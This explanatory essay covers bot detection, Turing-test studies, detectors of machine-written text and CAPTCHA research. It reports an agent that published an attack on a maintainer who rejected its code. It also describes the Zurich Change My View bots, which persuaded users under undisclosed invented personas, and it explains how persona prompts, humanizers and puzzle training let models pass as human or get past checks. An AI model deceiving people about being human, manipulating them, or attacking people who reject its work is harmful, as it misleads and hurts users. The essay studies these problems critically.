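# Telling bots from humans on the web, and what verification would change for social media and customer support

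## What has to be told apart, and how a check can be wrong

Bot detection means deciding whether a visit to a website, an account or a message comes from a person or a program. Site owners do it to keep out scrapers, spammers, ticket touts and anyone who opens accounts by the thousand. For a long time they relied on puzzles and on unobtrusive checks of how a visitor's browser behaved. Programs that run on language models can now read a page, fill in its forms and hold a conversation, so many of the signs that used to reveal a program no longer do. Governments and companies have therefore started to offer credentials as evidence that there is a human somewhere behind the screen. The usefulness of any of these checks depends on what the site needs to know.

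Take a shop that puts a new running shoe on sale at noon, one pair per customer. At three seconds past noon a visitor drops a pair into the basket. All that reaches the shop's server is a request, a few lines of text with a return address. As Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains (the company carries and filters traffic for millions of websites), a site usually cannot know whether one person with a keyboard and a screen is on the far side or a program working on its own. "Are you human?" is the obvious thing to ask, but it runs together four questions:

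- *Is a person acting now?* Somebody has a hand on the mouse at this moment. A site that lives on advertising cares about this, since it needs someone to look at the adverts.
- *Does a person stand behind the program?* Software may be doing the clicking for someone who will wear the shoes and answer for the order.
- *Is this person here only once?* The one-pair rule hangs on this alone. A man who fills thirty baskets by hand breaks the rule, and a program that buys one pair for its owner keeps it.
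- *Which person is it?* The shop needs a name and an address to deliver the shoes. It does not need them to let someone look at the shoes.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, designs a scheme in which a person's digital wallet obtains anonymous tokens and the browser spends one at each site. The site learns that some person vouches for the visitor, and it can limit each person to a fixed number of visitors in a given period, ideally one. By design, it does not learn who the person is or whether that person is the one reading. With an ordinary login, by contrast, a shop may know exactly which customer has signed in but not whether she is at the keyboard. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that a person, a simple script and an autonomous agent that one operator has enrolled can all hold identical login tokens.

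Sites often ask for more information than they need. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, object to checks that establish who is behind an account when the service only needs to know that it is a person. A selfie with a driving licence reveals who the person is, and leaves the site with sensitive documents to protect.

### Bots, agents and one person posing as many

A bot is a program that acts on a website or in a conversation without a person performing each action. A script that reloads a shoe page every second is a bot, and so is Googlebot, the crawler that fetches pages for Google's search index. An agent is a bot that runs on a language model and can read pages, click, type and carry out multi-step tasks.

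The difference between agents and simpler bots now matters to some services. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes a gate that admits agents and keeps plain scripts out. This reverses the usual CAPTCHA, an automatically generated and graded puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The reasoning is that a script can repeat a request with almost no computing power, whereas a language model uses computing power whenever it interprets a page or picks an action, much as a person uses time and attention.

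A bot network is a set of accounts that one operator controls and presents as separate people. It differs from a botnet, which originally meant a collection of hijacked computers. The general name for gaining influence in a system by posing as many participants is a Sybil attack. Douceur described it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, where many computers share a job and the system stays safe because a few faulty ones cannot outweigh the rest. That protection fails if one faulty computer can appear as hundreds. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions he called extreme and unrealistic. Most of the credential schemes now proposed for the web start from some version of that authority, which raises the difficult question of who it should be.

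A Sybil attack doesn't require AI, or even automation. One person with thirty email addresses can run one by hand. It doesn't require fake text either. Adler and colleagues imagine many invented accounts that only repost things real people wrote, so the only deception is about who is reposting.

In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta calls the resulting breakdown "Sybil collapse". One human runs a thousand convincing agents, and reviews, petitions and public consultations that were meant to count people stop meaning much. She separates this from "attribution collapse", where nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on a person's behalf, or in place of the person's own judgement. Her example of attribution collapse is an agent named MJ Rathbun, which submitted code to matplotlib, a popular open-source charting project. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected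 it, the agent published a blog post that called him weak and insecure. The person who had set the agent running stayed hidden and never had to answer for the attack.

### Three settings and some awkward visitors

Which of the questions matters most depends on the setting. At a gate on a web page, such as the shoe shop's checkout or a sign-up form, the site has seconds to decide about a stranger and mostly wants to prevent abuse. An account on a social network may last for years, and other users count it as one person's voice, so it matters a great deal whether its owner has forty others. In a support chat, the company usually runs the machine. The customer may wonder whether a person is answering, while the company wants to know which customer it is dealing with before it refunds an order.

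Someone who asks a language model to review a pair of shoes and pastes the result into a shop's review form is not a bot by the definition above, because a person performs each action. A detector of machine-written text might well flag the review anyway. Neither fact establishes whether the reviewer ever owned the shoes, which is presumably what the shop wants to know.

The reverse case is a worker who solves puzzles for a program, for a fraction of a cent each. A person acts at the moment of the check, but the program does everything before and after it. DiResta notes that agents have begun to hire people for jobs in the physical world, so the program may now recruit the worker itself.

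A blind customer uses a screen reader, which turns the page into speech, and may navigate by keyboard. She is operating the site herself and appears there only once, but she may never move a mouse. If she doesn't, a check that looks for the small irregularities in how a human hand moves a cursor has no movement to measure.

The last case is an assistant that books a concert ticket for its owner. It is both a bot and an agent, and it acts for a person. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between this and the owner booking by hand, and concludes that sites should judge visitors by their behavior, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." This seems right for a venue that wants to fill seats, but it works less well for sites that need to know how many different people are using them. An account that posts politely twice a week and never strains a server may still be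 the same operator's fortieth, and nothing in that account's behavior will show it.

Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report from Cloudflare's traffic that sessions often pass from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant. The answer to "Is a person acting now?" can therefore change within a single visit.

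### Half the traffic is not half the people

Headlines about bots outnumbering humans are based on real measurements. The *Bad Bot Report* (2026), from the French security group Thales, estimates that bots made up 53% of internet traffic in 2025, with malicious bots accounting for 40% of all traffic. Cloudflare (2025) found that on December 2 people made 47% of the requests for HTML pages on its network, and bots other than AI crawlers made 44%. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's figure for bots was 57.5% of webpage requests by June 2026.

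By Cloudflare's count of HTML traffic, bots had been ahead of humans for most of 2025, although press coverage treated June as the month they overtook them. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* puts the human share for that year at 43.5%. The result depends on counting only HTML. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, an angry blog post, fairly points out that Cloudflare's public dashboard shows about two-thirds human traffic when all types of content are counted. Cloudflare's own *The bot-dominated Internet* puts bots at nearly one-third of all activity. The figures probably differ because a person's browser also fetches every image, font and script on a page, while many crawlers fetch only the text.

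These numbers measure traffic, not how many participants are bots. If 100 people each read ten pages of a forum and one crawler copies 1,200 pages, bots account for 55% of the requests, even though everyone posting there is human. Much real bot traffic is of this kind. *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026 were collecting material to train AI models. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises figures from the security firm HUMAN, in which agents that click and type like a visitor made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, though Osmonbekov cites the same firm for growth of 7,851% in a year. A person can also generate bot traffic without noticing. An engineer in IBM's *The web's top user?* estimates that one question to a research agent may set off some 20 searches.

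A count of accounts would be a better guide to the odds of meeting a bot in conversation. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones. Those shares are far below half, but they don't show how much the accounts post.

The traffic figures also undercount bots that pass as human, while crawlers that announce themselves are easy to count. A company can count only the bots it recognises, and Osmonbekov observes that agents which imitate human browsing routinely get past the filters, so the tables record them as people.

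### Two kinds of error

A check can fail by letting a bot through as a person (a false acceptance) or by turning a person away as a bot (a false rejection). Many checks produce a score, and the site chooses the cutoff for blocking a visitor. A stricter cutoff blocks more bots but also more people.

The number of bots that get into a site depends on how many try to sign up as well as on how often the site's check errs. If 900 of 1,000 sign-ups are bots, a check that passes 95% of people and 5% of bots will admit about 95 people and 45 bots.

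| | Let in | Turned away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Bots | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All sign-ups | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The check is right 95 times in 100 about either kind of visitor, and yet 45 of the 140 new accounts, or 32%, are bots. The general rule is

share of bots among those admitted = (bots × their pass rate) ÷ (bots × their pass rate + people × their pass rate).

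If bots learn to pass half the time, 450 of them get in alongside the same 95 people, and bots' share of those admitted rises to 83%. When nine in ten sign-ups are bots, the check could let through only about one bot in a thousand to bring that share below 1%.

The problem gets worse if a bot can try again. Cloudflare says that on today's web, a client that a site has blocked can return under a new account with no damage to its reputation. If a bot has a 5% chance of getting in at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a better than even chance of getting in at least once within 14 tries. So an operator can move from the mild version of the example to the severe one by retrying, without better software. A limit on attempts only works if the site can tell that the fourteenth visitor is the same as the first, so the site also has to answer the question "is this person here only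 once?"

Vendors publish plenty about the bots they stop, but figures on people wrongly blocked are harder to find, because someone who gives up rarely reports it. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) covers 10,000 websites and four browser configurations. "Soft blocks" stopped the browsers on 7% to 15% of sites, and bot detection caused 82% of those blocks. The browsers were automated research tools, so a detection system that blocked them had correctly identified a machine, although Osmonbekov presents the blocks as detection systems misfiring on real traffic. The paper leaves a comparison with human browsing to future work, so it doesn't show how often people are wrongly blocked.

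The errors also affect some people more than others. Porcelli notes that people who share a network address draw the most challenges, especially users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Blind customers have reason to expect the same from any check that relies on mouse movement. A 5% false rejection rate may mean that one visitor in twenty is rejected by chance on a given day, or that the same one in twenty can never get in.

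A check that works well on a sign-up form heavily attacked by bots can do badly where bots are rare. Suppose the check from the table is used in a support chat where 20 of 1,000 apparent customers are bots. It stops 19 of the bots but also turns away 49 people, so 72% of those it refuses are real customers with a problem to report.

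## Recognising a machine by its conversation and writing

Alan Turing proposed his test, the imitation game, in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark, fooling 30% of judges in five minutes, comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

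In modern versions of the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. In the two-party version, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and says which is which, so a judge who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

Jones and Bergen ran the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass a Standard Three-Party Turing Test*, first posted in 2025 and published in PNAS in May 2026. In the main games, 284 people each played a judge or a human witness for eight five-minute rounds. Nearly 500 people took part across all the experiments, including a replication with 15-minute chats, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Some models received a persona prompt to play an introverted, nerdy student who is into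 internet culture. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games with this prompt and 36% without it. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have picked it half the time. Something in the conversations did distinguish GPT-4.5 from the people, but the judges took it for a sign of humanity, so reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine 73% of the time.

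Software can detect the difference between human and machine conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of programs on 557 pairs of the transcripts. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine text, identified the human conversation in 89% of pairs and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%, compared with 55% for the original judges. The persona prompt reduced Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59%, much as it had reduced people's, but hardly affected GPTZero's. Choosing between two transcripts is easier than the task on a real website, where each conversation has to be judged on its own. GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it labelled conversations one at a time.

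Unlike forum readers, the judges also knew a machine was present and could question it. A pass therefore shows that a model can pass as human in a short chat with a suspicious stranger. It doesn't show that the model thinks, and Bergen himself says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

He also thought the models needed people to tell them how to seem human. That may no longer be true. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt for a test in Finnish, a language with comparatively little training data, and told it to match the length of the human's answers. They expected the model to fail. Of 36 judges, 17 finished with the right answer, 16 with the wrong one and 3 undecided. The sample is too small to rule out that judges are right two times in three, but it gives no sign that using a smaller language protects people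 from being fooled.

Knowing the person may not help much. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's messages and had it chat with that author's friends and colleagues. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to rule out guessing. Voices seem harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

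### The wrong cues

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports experiments, run before ChatGPT existed, in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a machine had written profiles like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, and neither payment for right answers nor immediate feedback helped. Their answers agreed more than guesses would have, so they shared some wrong ideas. They took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human writer, though both were about as common in the machine's profiles. They took bad grammar as a sign of a machine, though it was slightly more common in profiles written by people. When the researchers selected machine profiles that fitted these beliefs, readers judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

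The Finnish judges made a similar mistake with a much newer model. Those who relied on language, especially slang and colloquial word forms, were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories and tastes worked somewhat better, as did questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models.

Which signs seem suspicious also depends on the reader. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared the reasons Wikipedia editors give for flagging pages with survey answers from students in Vermont. The students thought neutral, unemotional prose sounded like AI, while the editors, who expect neutral prose, were suspicious of enthusiasm. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that people are often noticing that a text doesn't suit its setting. They may be right about the mismatch, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the text. The em dash is another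 reputed sign of AI writing. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers who relied on folk signs of that kind were right five times and wrong five times.

Practice does seem to help, however. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether magazine and news articles were written by people or AI. Four rarely wrote with language models, and they did no better than chance but were confident in their answers. The other five frequently wrote with models, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. This skill does not always carry over to newer models. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, because they took informality as a sign of human writing.

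More ordinary professionals fall in between. In Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, admissions officers shown one machine essay and one human essay would have ranked the machine's as more suspicious about 70% of the time, assuming GPTZero correctly identified which was which. They had time to think and were reading essays of 250 to 500 words, whereas a reply on a social network is perhaps twenty words long.

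### How software detects machine text

A language model works by giving every possible next word a probability. A likelihood detector runs a text through such a model and records how probable each word was, given the words before it. The usual summary is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word *i* | the words before it)),

where N is the number of words. If the model gave every word a chance of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if it gave every word one in fifty, it is 50. Machine text tends to score low, since its author preferred probable words too. Refinements try to correct for the subject. The detector Binoculars divides the perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model finds another model's predictions, so that an odd topic alone doesn't make a text look human. DetectGPT makes small changes to the wording and checks how far the probability falls, on the theory that a model's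 own phrasing sits near a peak.

Developers of trained classifiers collect texts by people and by machines and train a neural network to tell them apart, without starting from a theory of how they differ. The network may pick up far subtler patterns than perplexity captures, but it returns only a label and a score. A plagiarism checker can point to the copied page, but, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes, an AI detector can't produce any such evidence for the accused to dispute.

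A watermark is a pattern that a model's provider deliberately adds to the model's text. In the best-known scheme, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule uses the previous word to mark part of the vocabulary, say half, as "green", and the model chooses green words more often than it otherwise would. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green by chance, give or take 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. A short reply gives weaker evidence, because the same share of a 20-word reply is only 14 green words, and chance alone produces 14 or more about 6% of the time. The scheme also needs the provider's cooperation, as Russell and colleagues note. An operator who runs an open model on his own computer can leave the watermark out.

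### Where detectors go wrong

The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on long, unedited texts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 by recent models, including Reddit posts. A detector with a true error rate of about 1.5% could still make no errors in 200 texts. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on application essays for an American master's program, and it flagged virtually none from the three years before ChatGPT was available.

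*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) restates the 2023 finding that detectors flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. The writers' plainer vocabulary made the text more predictable, and likelihood detectors treat predictability as a sign of machine writing. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants, so the complaint of bias against non-native speakers seems out of date for at least one leading product on full-length essays.

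Some free detectors still mistake non-native writers' work for a machine's. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tried 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT appeared. Binoculars flagged essentially none. The classifier RADAR flagged 88%, and a detector based on the rank of each word flagged all of them, which makes its results nearly useless. When human editors polished the manuscripts, the authors and ideas stayed the same, but one detector's false alarms rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%.

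Detectors have more trouble with text written partly by a person and partly by a machine than with text by foreign authors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rework 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 to different degrees. They then ran the results through a "humanizer", a commercial service that rewrites machine text to evade detectors.

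| Version of the abstract | Pangram flags | GPTZero flags |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| A model improved the prose | 64% | 38% |
| A model wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| A humanizer rewrote the model's versions | 1.5% | 4% |

So someone who lets a model tidy her own sentences is far more likely to get caught than someone who has a model write everything and pays for a tool to disguise it. I would give the last row less weight than the others because it rests on a single humanizer, Undetectable AI. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 such tools in October 2026 using scores from seven commercial detectors. Undetectable AI did worst, with its output averaging a 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for WriteHuman. The texts, settings and detectors differed between the two papers, and detector companies may also have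 learned to detect one product and not the other. An error rate for disguised text probably becomes outdated within months.

All 11 tools for disguising machine-written text changed or dropped a number, name or quotation in at least 35% of the documents that had one. Such errors would ruin a news article but would matter little to an operator posting fake opinions.

Wang and colleagues also found that two likelihood detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the text by 2026 models. A prompt had pushed those models into a stilted, long-winded style, so the detectors might perform differently on their everyday output. Binoculars cleared human writers in Park and colleagues' test, but that is of little use if it also clears machine text.

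All of these methods work less well on short texts, because a small bias has fewer words over which to add up. Turnitin, which sells detection to universities, suggests a minimum of 300 words and reported that its detector's results differed between native and non-native writers only below that length. Most posts, reviews and chat messages are much shorter. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) adds that detectors do poorly when a person and a model take turns writing a text.

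### The Change My View experiment

Forum readers aren't usually looking for machines. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Over about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there that language models had written. For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the writing model tailored its argument to fit. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

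The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, but these accounts did not. The moderators found out from the researchers and informed users in April 2025. In a draft paper, the team reported that its comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had said they suspected AI was involved.

That silence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the forum also tells its users not to accuse each other of using AI. Reddit's systems had suspended some of the accounts during the experiment, and the researchers said they had checked every comment by hand before posting it, so the accounts were not running unattended. But the comments still persuaded people who had come to the forum to scrutinise arguments, and those people engaged with them as they would with anyone else's.

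The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment, and that the bots had used invented trauma and guesses about people's private characteristics to change their minds. They also complained that the team had switched from the general arguments its ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The researchers answered that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and that the public needed to know what malicious operators could do. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum without releasing bots among its users. I think that is a strong reply as far as persuasion goes, but an offline study can't show whether users of a live forum would notice bots. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

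### Finding networks through links between accounts

The Zurich accounts shared an operator, which could not be seen from any single comment. Investigators of bot networks have long relied on such links between accounts. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), serious operations mix automated accounts with ones that people run, so researchers moved from judging accounts one by one to looking for coordination between them.

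Two unconnected accounts that each post ten times a day at random moments should post in the same minute about twice a month, because each post by the first has about a 0.7% chance (10 ÷ 1,440) of coinciding with one by the second. If two accounts posting at that rate coincide sixty times in a month, something connects them, even if every post reads as though a person wrote it. Shared links and hashtags can be used in the same way. Investigators connect the accounts that behave unexpectedly alike, then look for clusters. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes the usual method for finding clusters, modularity optimisation, which searches for groups of accounts with more connections among themselves than their total number of connections would predict.

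"Unexpectedly" is hard to define because real people also act alike. Thousands of football fans post in the same minute when someone scores, and members of a campaign group share the same petition because they believe in it. A cluster shows that accounts are acting together, but not that one person owns them all.

Language models have made some of this easier to evade. Spam networks used to push identical sentences into a trending topic, but a model can now give every account its own wording and personality. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that detectors built on fixed account features become markedly less accurate against bots that adapt their language and behavior. *TeleTwin* cites BotSim, a simulated network on which detectors trained on older data also did worse. An operator can vary the posting times as well. But he can't easily give up the common purpose, because accounts that never support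 the same product or candidate are of no use to him. Spreading out their activity to avoid notice also makes them look less like widespread public support.

Nobody knows what share of networks investigators catch today, because there is no full list of the ones they miss. *TeleTwin* avoids this problem by simulating discussion on the messaging service Telegram, so that all the networks in the simulation are known. A good score in the simulation would not show how well the method works against an operator who has read the paper.

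### Will text become useless as evidence?

Some argue that all text-based detection must eventually fail, because language models keep getting better at imitating human writing and once the imitation is perfect, there will be nothing left to detect.

The last step is sound mathematics. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that if *d* measures how far machine text and human text differ as distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, then no detector can rank a machine text above a human one with a probability higher than

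1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2.

At *d* = 0.1 the ceiling is about 60%, but this limit applies to a single text. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that small differences add up over many samples, so an account with 500 posts may be recognisable even if no single post is. This helps a platform judging an account with a long posting history much more than a shop judging one review.

I am less convinced that models are heading for *d* = 0. After a model has learned to imitate human text, companies train it to give answers that people find helpful, and these are often unlike what a person would type. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces the overuse of em dashes to the structured formatting of training data. GPT-4.5 without its persona convinced judges it was human only 36% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which commercial detectors classified text from base models, which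 haven't been through the later training, as human. Much of what detectors catch is therefore probably the style of an assistant, which may well persist as long as customers like it.

Looking for a chatbot's default style only catches people who haven't tried to change it. An operator can add a persona, start from a base model or pay for a humanizer, and doesn't have to keep the helpful tone. Writing style therefore seems useful for detecting most chatbot text, but not text from determined deceivers, whom websites most want to stop.

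People are also using models to write. Among the abstracts Karr and colleagues studied, Pangram flagged none from 2013 to 2015 and 15% from 2023 to 2025. Among the applicants Isley and colleagues studied, more than half of those in 2025 submitted at least one essay that a model had probably written. When so many people write this way, correctly identifying text as machine-written gives a site very little evidence about whether it is dealing with a person.

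## Puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines

If what visitors write does little to show whether they are human, a site can set them a task instead. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to vote online for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with a program of their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues use the episode to show why a poll might need a test that only people can pass.

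Most people must be able to pass such a test, current programs must fail it, and a computer must be able to write the questions and mark the answers by itself. If a computer couldn't write new questions, a site would run out of fresh puzzles, and a program could memorise the old ones.

The formal definition quantifies the first two conditions. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes with a probability above η could be used to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The test's security depends on that agreement. Nobody can prove that no program will ever pass, because people pass and, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program.

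Von Ahn and colleagues also required the test's code to be public, so that only the random numbers behind each puzzle are secret. Under their definition, a test that took its questions from a secret book would not be a CAPTCHA, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI.

A site can tell people from programs even if people are only modestly better at each puzzle, because it can set several. A program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row one time in a hundred. People are also more likely to make a mistake in a longer test, so the site has to allow some mistakes. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two pass rates, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as long.

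### Distorted text and image grids

The first widely used CAPTCHAs showed a distorted word and asked the visitor to type it. By 2014 automated tools could read such words with more than 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). That year Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which shows suspicious visitors a grid of photographs and asks them to pick out the motorcycles or traffic lights. Researchers had already beaten the common image CAPTCHAs of the day in 2010, according to *Dazed & Confused* (2023).

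Programs could solve around 70% of reCAPTCHA v2's image puzzles by 2016. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved all of them by adapting publicly available software, and their program needed about as many puzzles to pass as people did. They described a good CAPTCHA as the boundary between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human, and concluded that the web had entered "the age beyond captchas".

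A program that fails a site's puzzles now may learn to solve them later. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) presents a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. In a simulated year in which the site kept altering its images to defeat the solver, the solver recovered every month.

### TuringSpace

CAPTCHA designers have therefore looked for abilities that machines still lack, and spatial understanding is a leading candidate. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 puzzles, published in November, that a visitor solves by clicking and dragging. In one, the visitor has to get a sofa around the corner of a corridor, backing it out and turning it to try again if it jams. In others, the visitor works out what a person in the scene can see, where a falling block will land, or how objects move over as many as 16 frames.

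Each of the 125 puzzles is a small program that takes a random number, called a seed, and generates a scene, a checker that recognises a correct final state, and a worked solution. A new seed changes the layout, objects and viewpoint but not the ability the puzzle tests, so each program can produce endless versions of its puzzle. Ding and colleagues ran every puzzle on 100 seeds to confirm that its solution worked and that random clicking almost never solved it.

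They then gave people and models three versions of each puzzle. The last column of the table shows how often they solved all three.

| | Solved, on average | Solved all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3, the best open-weight model | 32.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training on the puzzles | 1.6% | 0.0% |
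| Qwen3.5-9B, after training on the puzzles | 33.1% | 12.8% |

(An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run.)

People's 20-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would not be enough to protect a busy sign-up form. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 sign-ups were bots. If each visitor had to solve one of these puzzles and every bot ran on GPT-6 Astra, 94 people and about 667 bots would get in, so 88% of the new accounts would be bots.

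Setting more puzzles would make the test more accurate but slower. Suppose the site wants to admit at least 95% of people and at most 5% of bots. If success on each puzzle is independent and matches the average rates, the site would have to set 33 puzzles and allow up to four mistakes. People would then pass about 96% of the time and GPT-6 Astra just under 5%. The human players needed 33.1 seconds per puzzle on average, so the whole test would take about 18 minutes, which few people would accept to buy running shoes.

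The gap may also be smaller than the table suggests. The models ran at medium reasoning effort, because a person solves a CAPTCHA in about half a minute. On one of the three sets of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.2% at its lowest effort setting and 83.2% at its highest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% to 74.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Ding and colleagues did not test. The human score comes from three of the paper's authors, who had not helped build the puzzles and played without a time limit. Their score is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, but it is a poor guide to how an 80-year-old would do on a phone.

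The strongest models fail mostly because they misread the screen. Ding and colleagues sorted 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that 57% came from misreading the screen and none from clicking in the wrong place. Thinking for longer did not reliably correct an initial mistake. In 74% of 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models, the model described a detail that was not in the screenshot, usually one that fitted its mistaken idea. Better machine vision would therefore probably remove many of the remaining failures, even if the models' reasoning did not improve.

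### Endless puzzles, endless lessons

A generator that never repeats a puzzle prevents a program from memorising answers, but it also supplies unlimited worked examples for training a model. The bottom two rows of the table show what a model can learn from them.

For each training example, the generator used a new seed to produce a scene and its solution. Ding and colleagues replayed the solution on the page, recording a screenshot before each click or drag, and kept the recording only if the checker accepted the result. They then trained the model to produce the right action from the screenshots and actions before it. They collected 500 recordings for each of 100 puzzles and 200 for each of the other 25, or 55,000 in total, without labeling any by hand.

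The training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, a model about 300 times its size. The test puzzles used different seeds and pictures from the training puzzles, so the model had learned something about the types of puzzle rather than just memorizing answers. It also improved on types of conventional CAPTCHA it had never trained on, from 56% to 74% on one collection and from 27% to 37% on another. Its score of 33.1% is still far below people's, but the model was small and answered without any written reasoning, and Ding and colleagues did not try the same training on a large one.

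A site could keep its generator private, so that outsiders would have the puzzles but not the solutions, and this would probably delay attackers for a while. Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out relying on that kind of secrecy, and their rule looks wiser now than it did in 2003, because an imitation generator has become easy to write. A coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the TuringSpace programs from short descriptions and revised them after people had reviewed them.

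The second and third conditions for a CAPTCHA conflict. The second requires puzzles to be hard for machines, and the third requires a computer to generate them and mark the answers. Developers also need automatic marking to train reasoning models, which improve fastest on tasks where a program can check their answers. A puzzle that meets the third condition therefore gives developers a convenient way to train a model to solve it.

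### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests show how fast the gap between people and machines can close even when designers try hard to prevent such training. François Chollet created the tests to measure reasoning in AI, not to guard websites, but Plesner and colleagues suggested the first version as a promising source of CAPTCHAs when people solved 80% of its puzzles and the best programs solved 31%. Several models now score 98.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a list kept by the foundation that runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the best models scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. By November 2026 the top score was 95.8%.

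The foundation suspects that training on generated puzzles explains part of this. According to its paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model probably invents new puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. As evidence, the paper quotes Google's Gemini 3 using the tests' standard number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

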